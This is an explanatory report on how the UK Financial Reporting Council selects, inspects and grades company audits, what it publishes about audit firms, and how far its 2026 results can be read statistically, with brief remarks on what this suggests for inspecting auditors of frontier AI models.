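# How the UK inspects and grades company audits, what it publishes about audit firms, and what that suggests for auditors of frontier AI models

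## Why auditors are inspected, and what an inspector can disclose

An audit inspection is a regulator's review of the work and evidence behind one completed company audit. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects the audits of listed companies, banks and certain insurers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audits of companies whose securities trade on public markets. Each regulator publishes only part of what it finds. They differ in which parts they publish, and the FRC has changed what it publishes over the years.

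### What an audit is, and why its quality is hard to see

A company's directors prepare its annual financial statements. An audit firm examines them, tests the evidence behind the figures, and gives an opinion on whether the statements show a true and fair view of the company's finances. UK law requires every company to have an audit unless it is exempt. The company chooses its auditor and pays the fee. At listed companies and banks, a group of directors called the audit committee handles much of this. It oversees the auditor and agrees the terms of the work.

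Most of the people who rely on the opinion have no part in any of this. Investors and lenders use audited accounts to decide where to put their money. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, estimated in its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) that tens of millions of people in the UK depend on audits, directly or indirectly, through their pensions, savings and jobs. Few of them will ever read an audit report. Companies select their own auditors, so an auditor who presses the directors hard is pressing the client. The Authority thought audit committees only a partial solution to this problem. The largest companies also have few firms to choose from. In 2019 the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) carried out 97% of the audits of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London market.

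The quality of an audit is hard to judge from outside. Suppose two companies have both prepared honest accounts. One company's auditor tests the large estimates, confirms balances with third parties and argues with management over the doubtful items. The other company's auditor accepts management's explanations and signs. Both give the same favourable opinion, and both opinions are correct. Readers of the two audit reports cannot tell which auditor did the checks, and may never find out. Poor work is exposed only if the accounts are wrong in a way that a good audit would have caught, and often only after the company has collapsed. Even a collapse is unreliable evidence of a poor audit, since well-audited companies fail for ordinary commercial reasons and a determined fraud can get past a careful auditor.

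Economists call this kind of service a credence good. The buyer relies on the seller to say how much work the job needs and to do it, and cannot tell afterwards whether the seller did it well. The theory predicts that auditors will be tempted to do too little work, do more than the job needs, or overcharge.

Audit committees are closer to the work than investors are, but they too see only part of it. In an FRC survey that the Competition and Markets Authority cited, 86% of respondents rated their external auditor "excellent" or "above average". FRC inspectors, who read the auditor's working papers, gave one of their top two grades to 73% of the FTSE 350 audits they inspected in 2017/18, against a target of 90%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because inspectors choose files partly by risk and a committee may be rating the service it received as much as the rigour of the testing.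 Still, if committees cannot see the evidence on file, one would expect them to rate audits more highly than inspectors do.

In the first UK inspections, in 2004/05, inspectors reviewed the files of 27 audits. According to The CFO's *Auditing the auditors* (2005), the written evidence was so thin that the inspectors frequently had to ask partners how they had reached their conclusions, and at some firms staff had signed off the completion of evidence after the date of the audit report. In two cases the gaps worried the inspectors enough that they asked a separate FRC panel to check the company's accounting. Shareholders could not have learned any of this from the published audit opinions. Until then the only outside check had been litigation, which generally starts only after somebody has lost money.

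### From review by the profession to public inspectors

For most of the twentieth century, auditors regulated themselves. In the United States, firms reviewed each other's work under a programme supervised from 1977 by a private body, the Public Oversight Board. The board had five members and was funded by dues from audit firms (Public Oversight Board, 2002). According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, it had no legal authority and depended on the firms' voluntary cooperation. Peer review also gives firms a reason to avoid harsh reports, because a firm that criticises a rival can expect rivals to review its own files later.

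The American arrangement ended after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that was then the seventh largest company in the country. In late 2001 Enron announced that it was restating $1 billion of earnings, and six weeks later it was bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding documents. The Supreme Court later reversed the conviction, but the firm had already closed. Senator Paul Sarbanes drafted a bill to create an independent inspector, which nearly all of the accounting profession opposed. To win Republican support, he made concessions to Mike Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, on the night before the committee vote. One concession made inspection reports partly confidential, and another kept disciplinary proceedings confidential until a firm had exhausted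 its appeals to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The bill then looked likely to wait until after the summer, but in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97–0, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, became law on 30 July 2002. The American secrecy rules therefore owe at least as much to a late bargain for votes as to any theory of how to improve audits.

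Britain followed, although it had not had a scandal like Enron. Patricia Hewitt, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, told Parliament in January 2003 that a new inspection unit inside the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) would take over the monitoring of listed-company audits from the professional bodies. Her opposition counterpart, Tim Yeo, broadly welcomed the plan but said self-regulation should always be the preferred option for professions such as accountancy. Both speeches are in Hansard (2003), the record of parliamentary debates. The new Audit Inspection Unit inspected 27 audits in its first year, 77 in its second and 103 in its third, according to the FRC's *Report to the Secretary of State* for the year to March 2007. In those years it published a single general report on the whole profession, with no findings against named firms. It consulted on a change in 2007, and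 the FRC's *Report to the Secretary of State* (2008) announced separate public reports on each firm that had had a full inspection. The first of these, on seven firms, came out in December 2008.

The FRC described UK auditing in both years as "fundamentally sound", though it added in 2007 that this was no guarantee against a scandal. A decade later, two company failures badly damaged the FRC's standing. BHS, a chain of department stores, failed in 2016, and PwC and its audit partner admitted misconduct in their audits of it. Carillion, a construction and services group that KPMG audited, went into liquidation in early 2018, and losses spread to its 30,000 suppliers. Parliamentary committees accused the FRC of being timid and too close to the firms it regulated. The government commissioned Sir John Kingman to examine the regulator. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's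 *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) found that the FRC could act against individual auditors but was "almost powerless" when it suspected problems throughout a firm, because ministers had told it to leave the registration of firms to the professional bodies. Kingman recommended replacing the FRC with a new statutory regulator. The FRC is still the inspector, but it has become tougher. The Financial Reporting Council's *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026) dates the regulator's focus on driving up audit quality, and on challenging firms over significant failures, from 2018.

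The FRC itself inspects the audits of public interest entities (PIEs) and some other large audits. PIEs are a category in UK law that covers listed companies, banks and other credit institutions, and certain insurers. Smaller audits are still self-regulated, in that the FRC delegates the inspection of most other audits, including those of large private companies, to professional bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants. It can take an inspection back. The FRC visits the largest firms every year but inspects only a small share of the audits in its own scope. By Kingman's figures, its 126 inspections in 2017/18 covered about 6% of them. It carried out 142 in 2022/23.

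### Four kinds of finding

An inspector of auditors can publish or withhold four kinds of finding: the result for a named company's audit, a firm's aggregate results, criticisms of the firm's internal systems, and enforcement decisions. A regulator can decide on each separately, so calling it "transparent" means little without specifying which kinds it publishes.

The result for a named company's audit is shared most narrowly. The Financial Reporting Council's *Audit Quality Review (overview)* (2023) explains that the FRC gives each audit it inspects one of four grades and sends a confidential report to the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee. Outsiders learn of the findings only if the committee mentions them in the company's annual report. Kingman wanted the regulator to work towards publishing every such report in full, including the grade, but he called this a major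 step that would require great confidence in the inspections, and proposed anonymised reports in the meantime. Publication is difficult partly because it also affects the audited company. The lowest grade does not necessarily mean that the accounts or the auditor's opinion were wrong, but a shareholder who reads that an audit needs "significant improvements" may well not make that distinction.

Firm-level results combine the grades and findings from a firm's audits, and name the firm but not the companies audited. CFO (2008) compared the UK reports of December 2008 with American practice. The PCAOB had published reports on individual firms from the start, listing significant deficiencies without naming clients, but gave no overall assessment. The British inspectors gave less accounting detail but did draw a conclusion, for example that Deloitte had generally done its work to "a good or acceptable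 standard". They had reviewed fewer than 20 audits at each firm, and warned readers not to take the findings as representative. At PwC they reviewed 16, so one more poor audit would lower the firm's share of good audits by about six percentage points, and a change of that size may reflect only which files the inspectors happened to pick.

Criticisms of a firm's system of quality management concern the policies, people and checks it relies on across all its audits, such as how it trains staff, rotates partners, stays independent of clients and reviews work before signing. (American texts call this a system of quality control.) A weakness here can affect audits that no inspector has opened, so these criticisms may tell a prospective client more than the grade on another company's audit. They are also awkward for the firm, because they reflect on its management and cannot be blamed on one bad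 team. The British reports of 2008 discussed such procedures publicly. The PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the PCAOB withholds its quality-control criticisms at first and publishes them only if the firm fails to address them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

Enforcement decisions are formal findings of misconduct or breach of standards, usually with a penalty. The FRC considers enforcement for every audit that receives one of its two lower grades, and it also opens cases on matters it learns of in other ways. These decisions can name everyone involved. In August 2018 the FRC announced fines of £3 million for KPMG and £80,000 for one of its partners over audits of the clothing retailer Ted Baker. The Competition and Markets Authority read 11 published UK cases and found that most involved a failure to challenge management or to gather enough evidence, while three involved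 a loss of independence. It also noted that some cases never become public. In the United States, Enzi's second concession still applies, and the SEC Historical Society notes that it gives firms a reason to litigate, because litigation can delay disclosure for years.

### The arguments for publication and for confidentiality

Publishing inspection findings about named firms helps clients and investors choose between them, and puts pressure on firms to improve. Simon Michaels of the audit firm BDO Stoy Hayward told Moody of *The Accountant* in 2008 that such reports would help audit committees make better-informed appointments. Accountancy Age's *Audit reports* expected public criticism to make a firm focus on fixing its faults. The argument for confidentiality is that a firm which can fix its faults in private has less reason to hide them from inspectors or contest every finding, and that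 outsiders may misread what is published. Michael Cleary of Grant Thornton feared that readers would take any criticism of an auditor out of context during a financial crisis. The small samples inspected give some support to the worry about misreading. The claim that confidentiality makes firms more open is weaker, because in 2005, when inspectors named no firms, not all of the Big Four would let them see detailed internal reports on individual audits. The arguments on both sides have hardly changed since. When the FRC consulted on its new approach in 2025, firms raised the risks of reputational damage and misinterpretation by the media, while users of audits asked for more explicit quality indicators and comparisons between firms.

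Frontier-model auditors are outside organisations that assess the most capable AI models, or their developers' safety practices, and report a conclusion. A weak assessment of a safe model can look just like a thorough one, so anyone who inspects these auditors will also have to decide which findings to disclose, to whom and when.

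## One audit under FRC inspection, from selection to grade

This example uses an invented engineering group, listed in London, that has grown by buying smaller companies and issued a profit warning last year. One of the six largest audit firms has audited its accounts and given a favourable opinion. The FRC publishes enough about its methods to show what would happen if inspectors picked this audit and how they would grade it.

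### Which audits the inspectors pick

How often the FRC inspects a firm's audits depends mainly on the firm's size. According to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), the FRC inspects audits at the twelve largest firms every year, and at other firms with PIE clients at least every three or six years, depending on the mix of those clients. In 2025/26 it inspected 116 audits, 103 of them at the six largest firms.

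Within each firm, the FRC chooses audits by the risk it sees in the audited company, the company's importance to the market, and whether its sector is one the FRC has announced as a priority. Signs of risk have included profit warnings, short selling of the company's shares and a recent change of auditor. The engineering group's profit warning would therefore make its audit more likely to be chosen. A place in the FTSE 350 would too, though probably by less than it once did. The FRC used to aim to inspect the audits of all FTSE 350 companies about every five years. It dropped that aim in April 2026, according to XBRL International's *FRC introduces evolved approach to audit supervision* (2026), a notice from a body that promotes a standard for digital company accounts.

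Audits picked for risk may be worse than a firm's audits as a whole. In 2025/26 the FRC therefore added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms, and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. This is evidence against risk-based selection lowering the results, but the comparison covers at most 103 audits and could easily miss a modest difference.

### What the inspectors read

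Inspectors do not audit the company again. They choose a few areas that matter most to the accounts and carry the greatest risk, and read the auditor's work on those. In 2025/26 they most often chose:

- revenue recognition, meaning when and how much income the company records
- impairment, meaning whether the company should write down assets that have lost value
- the lead auditor's oversight of other auditors who work on parts of a group
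- tests of journals, the ledger entries through which managers could manipulate the figures
- valuations of investments, property and financial assets
- provisions for future losses, including bad loans

For the engineering group, impairment would be an obvious choice for inspection because the group has bought many companies, and so would revenue from long contracts. On every inspection, the inspectors also looked at how the team had planned the audit and assessed its risks, and at what it had told the audit committee.

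In each area, the inspectors ask whether the auditor gathered enough good evidence and made sound judgements. The Financial Reporting Council says it does not assess compliance with all the relevant standards and regulations, "either by using checklists or otherwise". This keeps the inspectors' attention on the large, doubtful figures, where a poor audit does most harm. It also means that a grade covers only the work the inspectors read. If the engineering group's auditor did careless work on inventory and the inspectors did not select inventory for review, the grade will not reflect it.

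Sometimes inspectors cannot see everything that the auditor saw. Suppose the engineering group is defending a lawsuit and has set aside money based on its lawyers' advice. It shows the advice to its auditor, who relies on it. The UK government's March 2021 white paper on audit reform explained that the FRC cannot obtain such legally privileged documents unless the company agrees, even when the auditor has already read them. Some companies had agreed for an inspection but not for an investigation. In *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance* (2022), its response to the consultation on the white paper, the government left the law unchanged and suggested workarounds, such as a data room where the regulator could read a document without keeping a copy.

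### A weak test of impairment

The most common serious criticism of audit work on impairment is that the auditor accepted management's assumptions too readily.

The engineering group values one of the businesses it bought at £180 million in its accounts, and each year it has to check that the business is still worth at least that much. Management expects the business to produce £12 million of cash next year and that figure to grow by 3% a year indefinitely. It discounts future cash at 9% a year, because money later is worth less than money now. On those assumptions the business is worth 12 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = £200 million, which is £20 million more than the recorded value, so the group writes nothing off. If growth is one percentage point lower, at 2%, the business is worth 12 ÷ (0.09 − 0.02), or about £171 million, and the group has to write off about £9 million.

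A careful auditor would compare the 3% with the business's past growth, its order book and independent forecasts for the industry, and would test how much changing the assumption alters the result. In this hypothetical file, the inspectors find only a note of a meeting at which the finance director explained the 3%, and a comment that it seemed reasonable.

Real inspections have found similar problems. The FRC's *Audit Quality Review* report of October 2025 on key findings and good practice covers two years of inspections at the twelve largest firms. Of the key findings on impairment, 68% concerned how auditors challenged and evaluated management's assumptions, such as short-term cash flows and long-term growth rates. Another 18% concerned the accuracy of management's models, including material errors that auditors had missed. The FRC also described auditors who did this well. Some used outside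 data, specialists and site visits, and in some cases their challenge led the company to change its impairment charge. The accountancy website CPIA, summarising the FRC's 2026 results, reported that impairment featured in 49% of inspections with findings, and counted eleven key findings on it, up from seven a year earlier.

Before they settle their findings, the inspectors discuss the weaknesses with the engagement partner, who leads the audit, and with other senior members of the team. The partner may be able to point to evidence elsewhere on the file, such as an industry forecast saved under another heading. If there is none, saying that the team thought hard about the growth rate will not help much, because the inspectors cannot tell whether it did without a written record.

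### From findings to a grade

The inspectors then sort what they found by importance. A key finding concerns the sufficiency or quality of the audit evidence, the appropriateness of a key judgement, or another important matter. It need not be about a number; the key findings the FRC published in 2025 include a failure to respond adequately to threats to the auditor's independence, and files with missing working papers. What the FRC calls "other findings" are less serious but still call for specific action on future audits. The inspectors raise smaller matters with the audit firm separately and leave them out of the inspection report.

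The FRC gives the audit as a whole one of four grades:

| Grade | What the FRC means by it | Findings that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1) | Nothing to improve that was significant enough to report | No key or other findings |
| Limited improvements required (2) | One or more areas to improve, of limited significance | Other findings only, however many |
| Improvements required (3) | One or more key findings that call for more substantive improvement | At least one key finding |
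| Significant improvements required (4) | Significant concerns about evidence, key judgements or another substantive matter, such as independence | At least one key finding, of greater severity |

Three invented examples show how inspectors get from findings to a grade. At a retailer, they review four areas of the audit and notice only that two working papers lack cross-references. They mention this to the firm but leave it out of the report, and the audit gets grade 1. At a housebuilder, they make nine findings, none serious enough to be a key finding, so the audit gets grade 2. For example, the team explained one sample size poorly, tested one set of contracts late, and relied on a surveyor without recording the surveyor's qualifications. At the engineering group, the inspectors record the work on revenue as good practice but make the untested growth rate a key finding. That audit gets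 grade 3, or grade 4 if they think the failure is severe enough.

So the housebuilder's audit gets a positive result with nine reported findings, while the engineering group's audit does not, with only one. This is sensible because an auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and one large unsupported figure can make them misleading, however well the team tested everything else. If the grade were an average across areas, good work on revenue could make up for missing work on impairment, which would not help a shareholder who had relied on the profit figure.

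The drawback is that a grade shows very little about carelessness spread thinly across a file. The housebuilder's audit had nine small lapses and would have had the same grade with one. Nine lapses may have a common cause, such as a partner who reviewed the work in a hurry, and the same partner may miss something bigger next year. The report lists all nine findings, and the firm has to propose an action for each, but statistics built on grades don't show how many there were. They also don't distinguish an audit with one key finding from an audit with four, if both get grade 3.

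The grade depends almost entirely on how the inspectors classify each weakness, since the rule about numbers plays a small part and applies only afterwards. The FRC says inspectors use judgement to classify the findings, considering them "both individually and collectively". Presumably, inspectors who saw a common cause behind several lapses in the housebuilder's audit could treat them together as one key finding.

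The engineering group's grade could depend on a fine judgement. If the group makes a profit of £300 million a year, a possible write-off of £9 million would hardly concern a shareholder, and an inspector might reasonably call the weak testing an "other" finding. If it makes £15 million, the same write-off would remove more than half of the year's profit. The audit drops from grade 2 to grade 3 somewhere between those cases, and two experienced inspectors might well disagree about where. Choosing between grades 3 and 4 takes a further judgement about severity. According to the FRC, 219 audits fell below grade 2 in the five inspection years to 2022/23, and about a quarter of those got grade 4. Only three audits got grade 4 in 2025/26.

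Several of the Big Four firms and representatives of audit committees told the government in 2021 that inspections focused on individual areas of an audit at the expense of its overall quality. The grading rule is open to that complaint, but a grade based on overall impression would leave even more to the inspector's discretion and be harder for a firm to contest. When the Financial Reporting Council later consulted on its new approach to supervision, the professional bodies that inspect smaller audits went further, preferring an emphasis on culture and learning to a continued emphasis on grades. The FRC has kept the four grades, but since April 2026 it has supplemented graded inspections with other reviews, some of which, such as follow-up inspections, carry no grade.

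### What follows from a low grade

A low grade is a criticism of the auditor's work, and the accounts and the opinion may be right even after a grade 4. The business that the engineering group bought may grow at 3% for the next decade, but the group's auditor would then have been right by luck, because it signed without good reason to expect that growth.

Inspectors therefore need a way to find out whether a poorly supported opinion was also wrong. When an audit gets a grade of 3 or 4, the FRC may require the firm to take remedial action, reconsider whether its opinion remains appropriate, or both. The engineering group's auditor might have to collect the evidence it should already have had. If industry forecasts support growth of 3%, the opinion stands and the audit keeps its low grade. If they point to 2%, the company may also have to correct its accounts.

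A low grade can also lead to enforcement, but it carries no penalty of its own. The FRC's enforcement division imposes sanctions through a separate process, the Audit Enforcement Procedure. *FRC updates UK audit enforcement rules with wider resolution options* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the FRC overhauled the procedure in June 2026 and widened the range of actions it can take over audit failings. The risk of enforcement, as well as harm to its reputation, gives a firm facing a grade 3 a reason to contest whether a finding is "key" while the inspectors are still discussing the file.

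### Who sees the report

The confidential report to the firm and the audit committee chair sets out which areas the inspectors reviewed, their key and other findings, any good practice, and the actions the firm proposes. The FRC also offers the chair a call to explain what the findings mean for the quality of the audit. The call is useful because a chair who sees one such report in several years has little to compare it with.

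Everyone else sees only part of this information. The FRC lists the audits it has inspected on its website and updates the list every quarter, but doesn't include grades. Its report on the 2018/19 inspections also included such a list. The FRC also publishes firm-level results, and collections of key findings with the names of firms and companies removed. An investor in the engineering group could learn that the FRC had inspected the audit, what share of the audit firm's results were positive, and that the auditors of an unnamed company had failed to challenge a growth rate.

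In principle, the fragments can reveal more than the FRC intends. If every inspected audit at a firm had a positive result, anyone could combine the published percentage with the list and work out that each listed company's audit was graded 1 or 2. This does not work for firms with mixed records, although shareholders in those firms' clients would most like to know the grades.

### The attempt to publish individual reports

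In 2018, Kingman recommended publishing these reports in two steps, first anonymised and later in full. For the first step, he pointed to the practice of the US and Dutch regulators, according to the UK government's *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance* (2021), a supplement to the white paper.

The FRC tested the interim step on a sample of reports and abandoned it. It had to remove so much to hide the company's identity that what remained was "anodyne" and of little use to investors. For example, anyone who follows the industry would recognise a London-listed engineering group from a report about the growth forecast for its recent acquisition. Without those details, readers would learn only that an auditor should have challenged an assumption.

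The FRC then designed a short summary that would name the company and include the assessment of the audit. It planned to publish these summaries, but the law only requires it to publish aggregated findings. To publish the report on an individual audit, in any form, it needs the consent of both the audit firm and the company. A firm has more reason to consent when its audit gets a grade 1 than when it gets a grade 4, so the published reports would make auditing look better than it is. In March 2021 the government said it would legislate to let the regulator publish without consent, with safeguards for sensitive information about companies.

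The main argument for publishing inspection results for individual audits is that shareholders vote on appointing the auditor without knowing what inspectors thought of the last audit. Firm-level results are a poor substitute because they describe a firm's inspected audits in general, while the shareholders' company is audited by one team. Investors who responded to the white paper generally wanted more openness, although some preferred that the regulator seek consent first.

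The Big Four, their smaller competitors and many companies opposed publication without consent. They argued that readers could easily misinterpret the reports, and pointed out that no other audit regulator published equivalent reports without anonymising them. The lack of precedent is a weak argument, because some regulator has to be first. The risk of misreading is real, as the meaning of grade 4 shows, and the obvious remedy is to publish an explanation with the grade. But a full explanation of the engineering group's grade would have to discuss the group's private forecasts. The government itself had warned in 2021 that companies might cooperate less with their auditors if they feared that sensitive information would become public. Neither the white paper nor the response gave evidence of how often that would happen. A summary that named the area and type of failure but left out the forecasts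 would seem to avoid most of the harm.

By May 2022 the government had dropped the idea of a specific law on inspection reports, and it asked the FRC to keep seeking consent to publish where possible. It accepted that a firm might withhold consent to suppress an embarrassing report. For such cases it planned to rely on the general powers of the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, the regulator intended to replace the FRC. The new regulator would be able to publish without consent as a last resort, in the public interest and after discussion with those involved. In the meantime the FRC would strengthen its guidance to audit committees on what they should disclose about inspections.

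The new regulator was never created. In the *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (2026), dated 19 January, the business minister Blair McDougall told a parliamentary committee that the government would not go ahead with its audit reforms. He said that some of the measures would raise costs for business when the priority was growth, that major reform had become less pressing as audits and their regulation improved after Carillion, and that parliamentary time was short. The chief executive of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) was disappointed but agreed that audit quality had improved vastly since 2018, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). Shareholder and business bodies were more alarmed, telling the government that more companies could collapse without adequate warning, according to Bloomberg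 Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026).

The planned power to publish without consent was dropped along with the bill, and the obstacle the FRC met in 2021 remains. McDougall promised to put the FRC on a proper statutory footing when parliamentary time allows, but did not mention inspection reports.

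## The FRC's 2026 annual review: what it publishes and how far the numbers can be read

The FRC cannot publish its report on an individual audit without consent, so outsiders judging an audit firm's work depend mainly on the regulator's annual review of audit quality. The latest review came out in July 2026 and covers the 2025/26 inspection year. Almost all the accounts whose audits were inspected had year-ends between June 2024 and May 2025, so the review appeared roughly 14 to 25 months after those year-ends.

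### What the review contains

The FRC publishes more about larger firms. Each of the six largest (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) has its own appendix. Together they carry out 78% of PIE audits and earn 95% of the fees. Each appendix shows how the firm's inspected audits were spread across the grades in each of the last five years, describes the key findings without naming the companies, and sets out the main weaknesses in the firm's system of quality management. It also includes the firm's own annual evaluation of that system, the results of its internal inspections, and a one-page response from the firm. The appendices combine grades 1 and 2, so a reader cannot tell a firm whose audits were nearly all faultless from one whose audits nearly all had lesser findings.

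The FRC makes some specific criticisms of firms' quality systems. EY's transparency report, the firm's yearly public account of itself, had disclosed two severe deficiencies in its quality system. One concerned the rules that limit how long a partner can stay on a client's audit, and the other concerned the firm's handling of a whistleblowing report. The FRC found that the disclosure had too little detail for readers to understand how the problems arose. EY also did not mention that it was still working out how far individuals were responsible, and someone who read only its report would not have known that anything was missing.

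The next six firms (Crowe, Grant Thornton, Johnston Carmichael, MHA, PKF Littlejohn and RSM) share one appendix. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council planned to publish only combined results for them, but in July it added a short overview of each firm by name, for the first time. The inspection figures are still pooled. Over three years, 12 of 24 audits had a positive result and two got grade 4. The FRC says that three of the six firms had positive or generally positive results and three had poorer ones. It does not list which firms are in each group, but the overviews describe inspection results at Grant Thornton, Johnston Carmichael and RSM as positive or largely positive, and those at Crowe, MHA and PKF Littlejohn as below the required standard. Describing each firm's results in words is arguably more honest than giving a percentage, because each firm had about four inspections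 and a single audit would move its percentage by about 25 points.

Another two dozen firms audit PIEs. The review names them in a list and includes their results only in totals.

### What stays private

The FRC keeps back a good deal more than the reports on individual audits. The following do not reach the public:

- the report on each inspected audit, which goes to the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee
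- supervisor letters, which the FRC will send each year to the twelve largest firms, setting out its priorities for the firm and the supervision it plans
- the detailed action plans that tell a firm what to do about its findings
- most of the conditions and undertakings attached to a firm's registration as an auditor of PIEs (the FRC imposes a condition, while the firm agrees to an undertaking)
- the findings on the quality systems of the next six firms, apart from a short summary

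The registration conditions may matter most to a company choosing an auditor. In one case, the FRC required a firm, which it does not name, to write and carry out a plan for improving its audits. The FRC later replaced the conditions with a year of undertakings once it saw progress. Its website gives the number of firms under conditions or undertakings, but it decides case by case whether to publicise them. An audit committee could therefore appoint a firm without knowing that its registration was subject to conditions, unless the firm told it.

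The FRC reports whether its inspectors made "numerous" or "limited" findings on the quality systems of the next six firms, and in which areas. The information is also old. For MHA, it relates to the system as the firm evaluated it in December 2023, and the FRC will report its next results to the firm. MHA's own transparency report gave more recent and worse news: the firm could not conclude that its system was operating effectively as at 31 March 2025. In this case, the public learned more from the firm's duty to evaluate itself than from the regulator's inspection.

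Some misconduct cases stay private too. When the FRC consulted on its enforcement procedure, it could either open a full investigation or deal with a firm through a private process called Constructive Engagement. It proposed adding a version of that process with a public outcome. The Investment Association represents investment managers, who are among the main users of audits. Its *IA response to the Consultation on the FRC's Audit Enforcement Process* (2026) welcomed the proposal as a sensible middle course.

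### The results for 2025/26

The FRC inspected 116 audits, and 79% had a positive result, the same share as the year before. Three got grade 4, down from ten. At the six largest firms, 83% of results were positive, compared with 46% at all the other firms.

The 79% was unchanged because the six largest firms appear to have slipped slightly while the rest improved. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) put the largest firms at 86% for the previous year and the others at 38%. But the smaller firms had six positive results in both years, out of 16 inspections in 2024/25 and 13 in 2025/26. Their share rose only because there were three fewer inspections and three fewer poor results, and the FRC had also inspected a different set of firms. The FRC warns readers to take particular care with this trend, although it also calls the recent improvement encouraging.

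The fall in the number of grade 4 audits looks more substantial. BDO had one, down from four the year before, and firms outside the largest six had two, down from five. But these numbers are still small, and if the underlying rate had been the same in both years, chance alone would produce a change at least this large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. The fall is probably real, but another year with only three or four grade 4 audits would be much better evidence than the drop.

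### What a sample of twenty audits can show

The FRC inspected 14 audits at BDO, and seven had a positive result. BDO had 206 audits within the FRC's scope, according to the 2025 review. A different 14 might have produced five positive results, or nine. It would be more useful to know what share of all the firm's audits would have been positive if the FRC had inspected every one.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible answers. The familiar textbook formula works badly for small samples with results near 100%. For a firm with 18 positive results out of 20, it gives a range from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids impossible answers of this kind. If *p* is the share observed, *n* the number of audits inspected, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

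[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For BDO, *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 14. The middle of the range is 0.5, and the margin on either side is 1.96 × √(0.0179 + 0.0049) ÷ 1.274, or about 0.23. The range therefore runs from 27% to 73%. Over many samples, ranges calculated in this way contain the true share about 95% of the time. Applying the same formula to every group in the review gives these results:

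| Firm or group | Positive results | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Deloitte | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| EY | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| PwC | 17 of 19 | 89% | 69% to 97% |
| Forvis Mazars | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| BDO | 7 of 14 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Six largest firms together | 86 of 103 | 83% | 75% to 89% |
| All other firms together | 6 of 13 | 46% | 23% to 71% |

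The order of the Big Four doesn't show which firm does better audits. KPMG comes first because it had one audit below grade 2, while the other three firms had two each. That small difference can look large when reported as a lead of six percentage points over PwC.

The gap between Forvis Mazars's 70% and KPMG's 95% could be due to chance, though only just, because the Forvis Mazars figure is based on ten inspections. The firm's fall from 90% the year before amounts to two audits and could also be due to chance. The FRC does not take that fall as a sign of overall decline, partly because the findings were fewer and less severe.

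BDO's audits were very probably worse than Deloitte's, but the data leave the size of the difference very uncertain. The observed gap is 40 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from about 9 to 64. This interval is a better test than comparing the two firms' separate ranges, which overlap slightly, between 70% and 73%. For the firms to be equally good, both would have to be at the far end of their ranges at once, which is unlikely.

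BDO's result is hard to explain by chance, even allowing for the fact that one of the six firms had to come last. If all six were equally good, the chance of BDO doing this badly against the other five combined would be about two in a thousand. Multiplying by six, to allow for picking out the worst firm afterwards, raises it to about one in a hundred. BDO also had seven positive results out of 14 in the previous year. With the two years combined, the ranges are 33% to 67% for BDO and 80% to 97% for Deloitte, and they no longer overlap.

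The gap between the six largest firms and all the others is 37 points, and its interval, from about 11 to 61, also excludes zero. But hardly any of the smaller firms are close to their group's average, since the FRC reports consistently good results at some and poor results at others.

Pooling several years of results is the obvious way to get more information from small samples. The FRC does this for the six firms after the largest six, explaining that single-year movements in their results are likely to mislead. For the largest six, it still leads with a one-year percentage. But pooling also means that when a firm improves, its old results count against it for longer.

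### How the choice of audits affects the figures

These intervals account only for chance in which audits were selected. They would be exactly right if the FRC chose audits at random, but it chooses most of them because the company is important or the audit looks risky. A firm whose clients are in trouble may get worse results than one with easier clients, even if its auditors are equally careful. This could explain some of the gap between BDO and Deloitte, but readers can't work out how much from the published figures.

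In 2025/26 the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality. This does not rule out a real difference, and the FRC gives neither the size of the sample nor its grades. If 20 of the 103 audits were lower-risk, and the true shares of positive results were 90% for those and 80% for the rest, a conventional significance test would miss the difference about three times in four.

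Adding the lower-risk sample also made the figures less comparable over time. The 86% for 2024/25 came from audits chosen in the old way, while the 83% for 2025/26 came partly from audits expected to be easier. If those audits were easier, the largest firms' results on comparable audits fell by a little more than three points. The FRC did not add a lower-risk sample at the other firms, so part of the gap between 83% and 46% may also come from the choice of audits, though this seems unlikely to explain much of a gap that large.

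The results can also depend on which audits the FRC leaves out. It picked 20 PwC audits for inspection but excluded one, of the retailer WH Smith, after its Conduct Committee opened an investigation into that audit while the inspection was still under way. An investigation is not a finding against the auditor. But if the audit had stayed in and received a low grade, PwC's share would have been 85% instead of 89%. Excluding audits under investigation will tend to improve firms' results, since the FRC does not open investigations at random.

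### Why the professional bodies' 92% is a different measure

The FRC publishes its own results alongside those of the professional bodies that inspect smaller audits on its behalf. These bodies gave one of their top two grades to 92% of the audits they inspected at firms that also audit PIEs. The figures do not show that these firms are better than the FRC thinks, or that the professional bodies are lenient with their own members.

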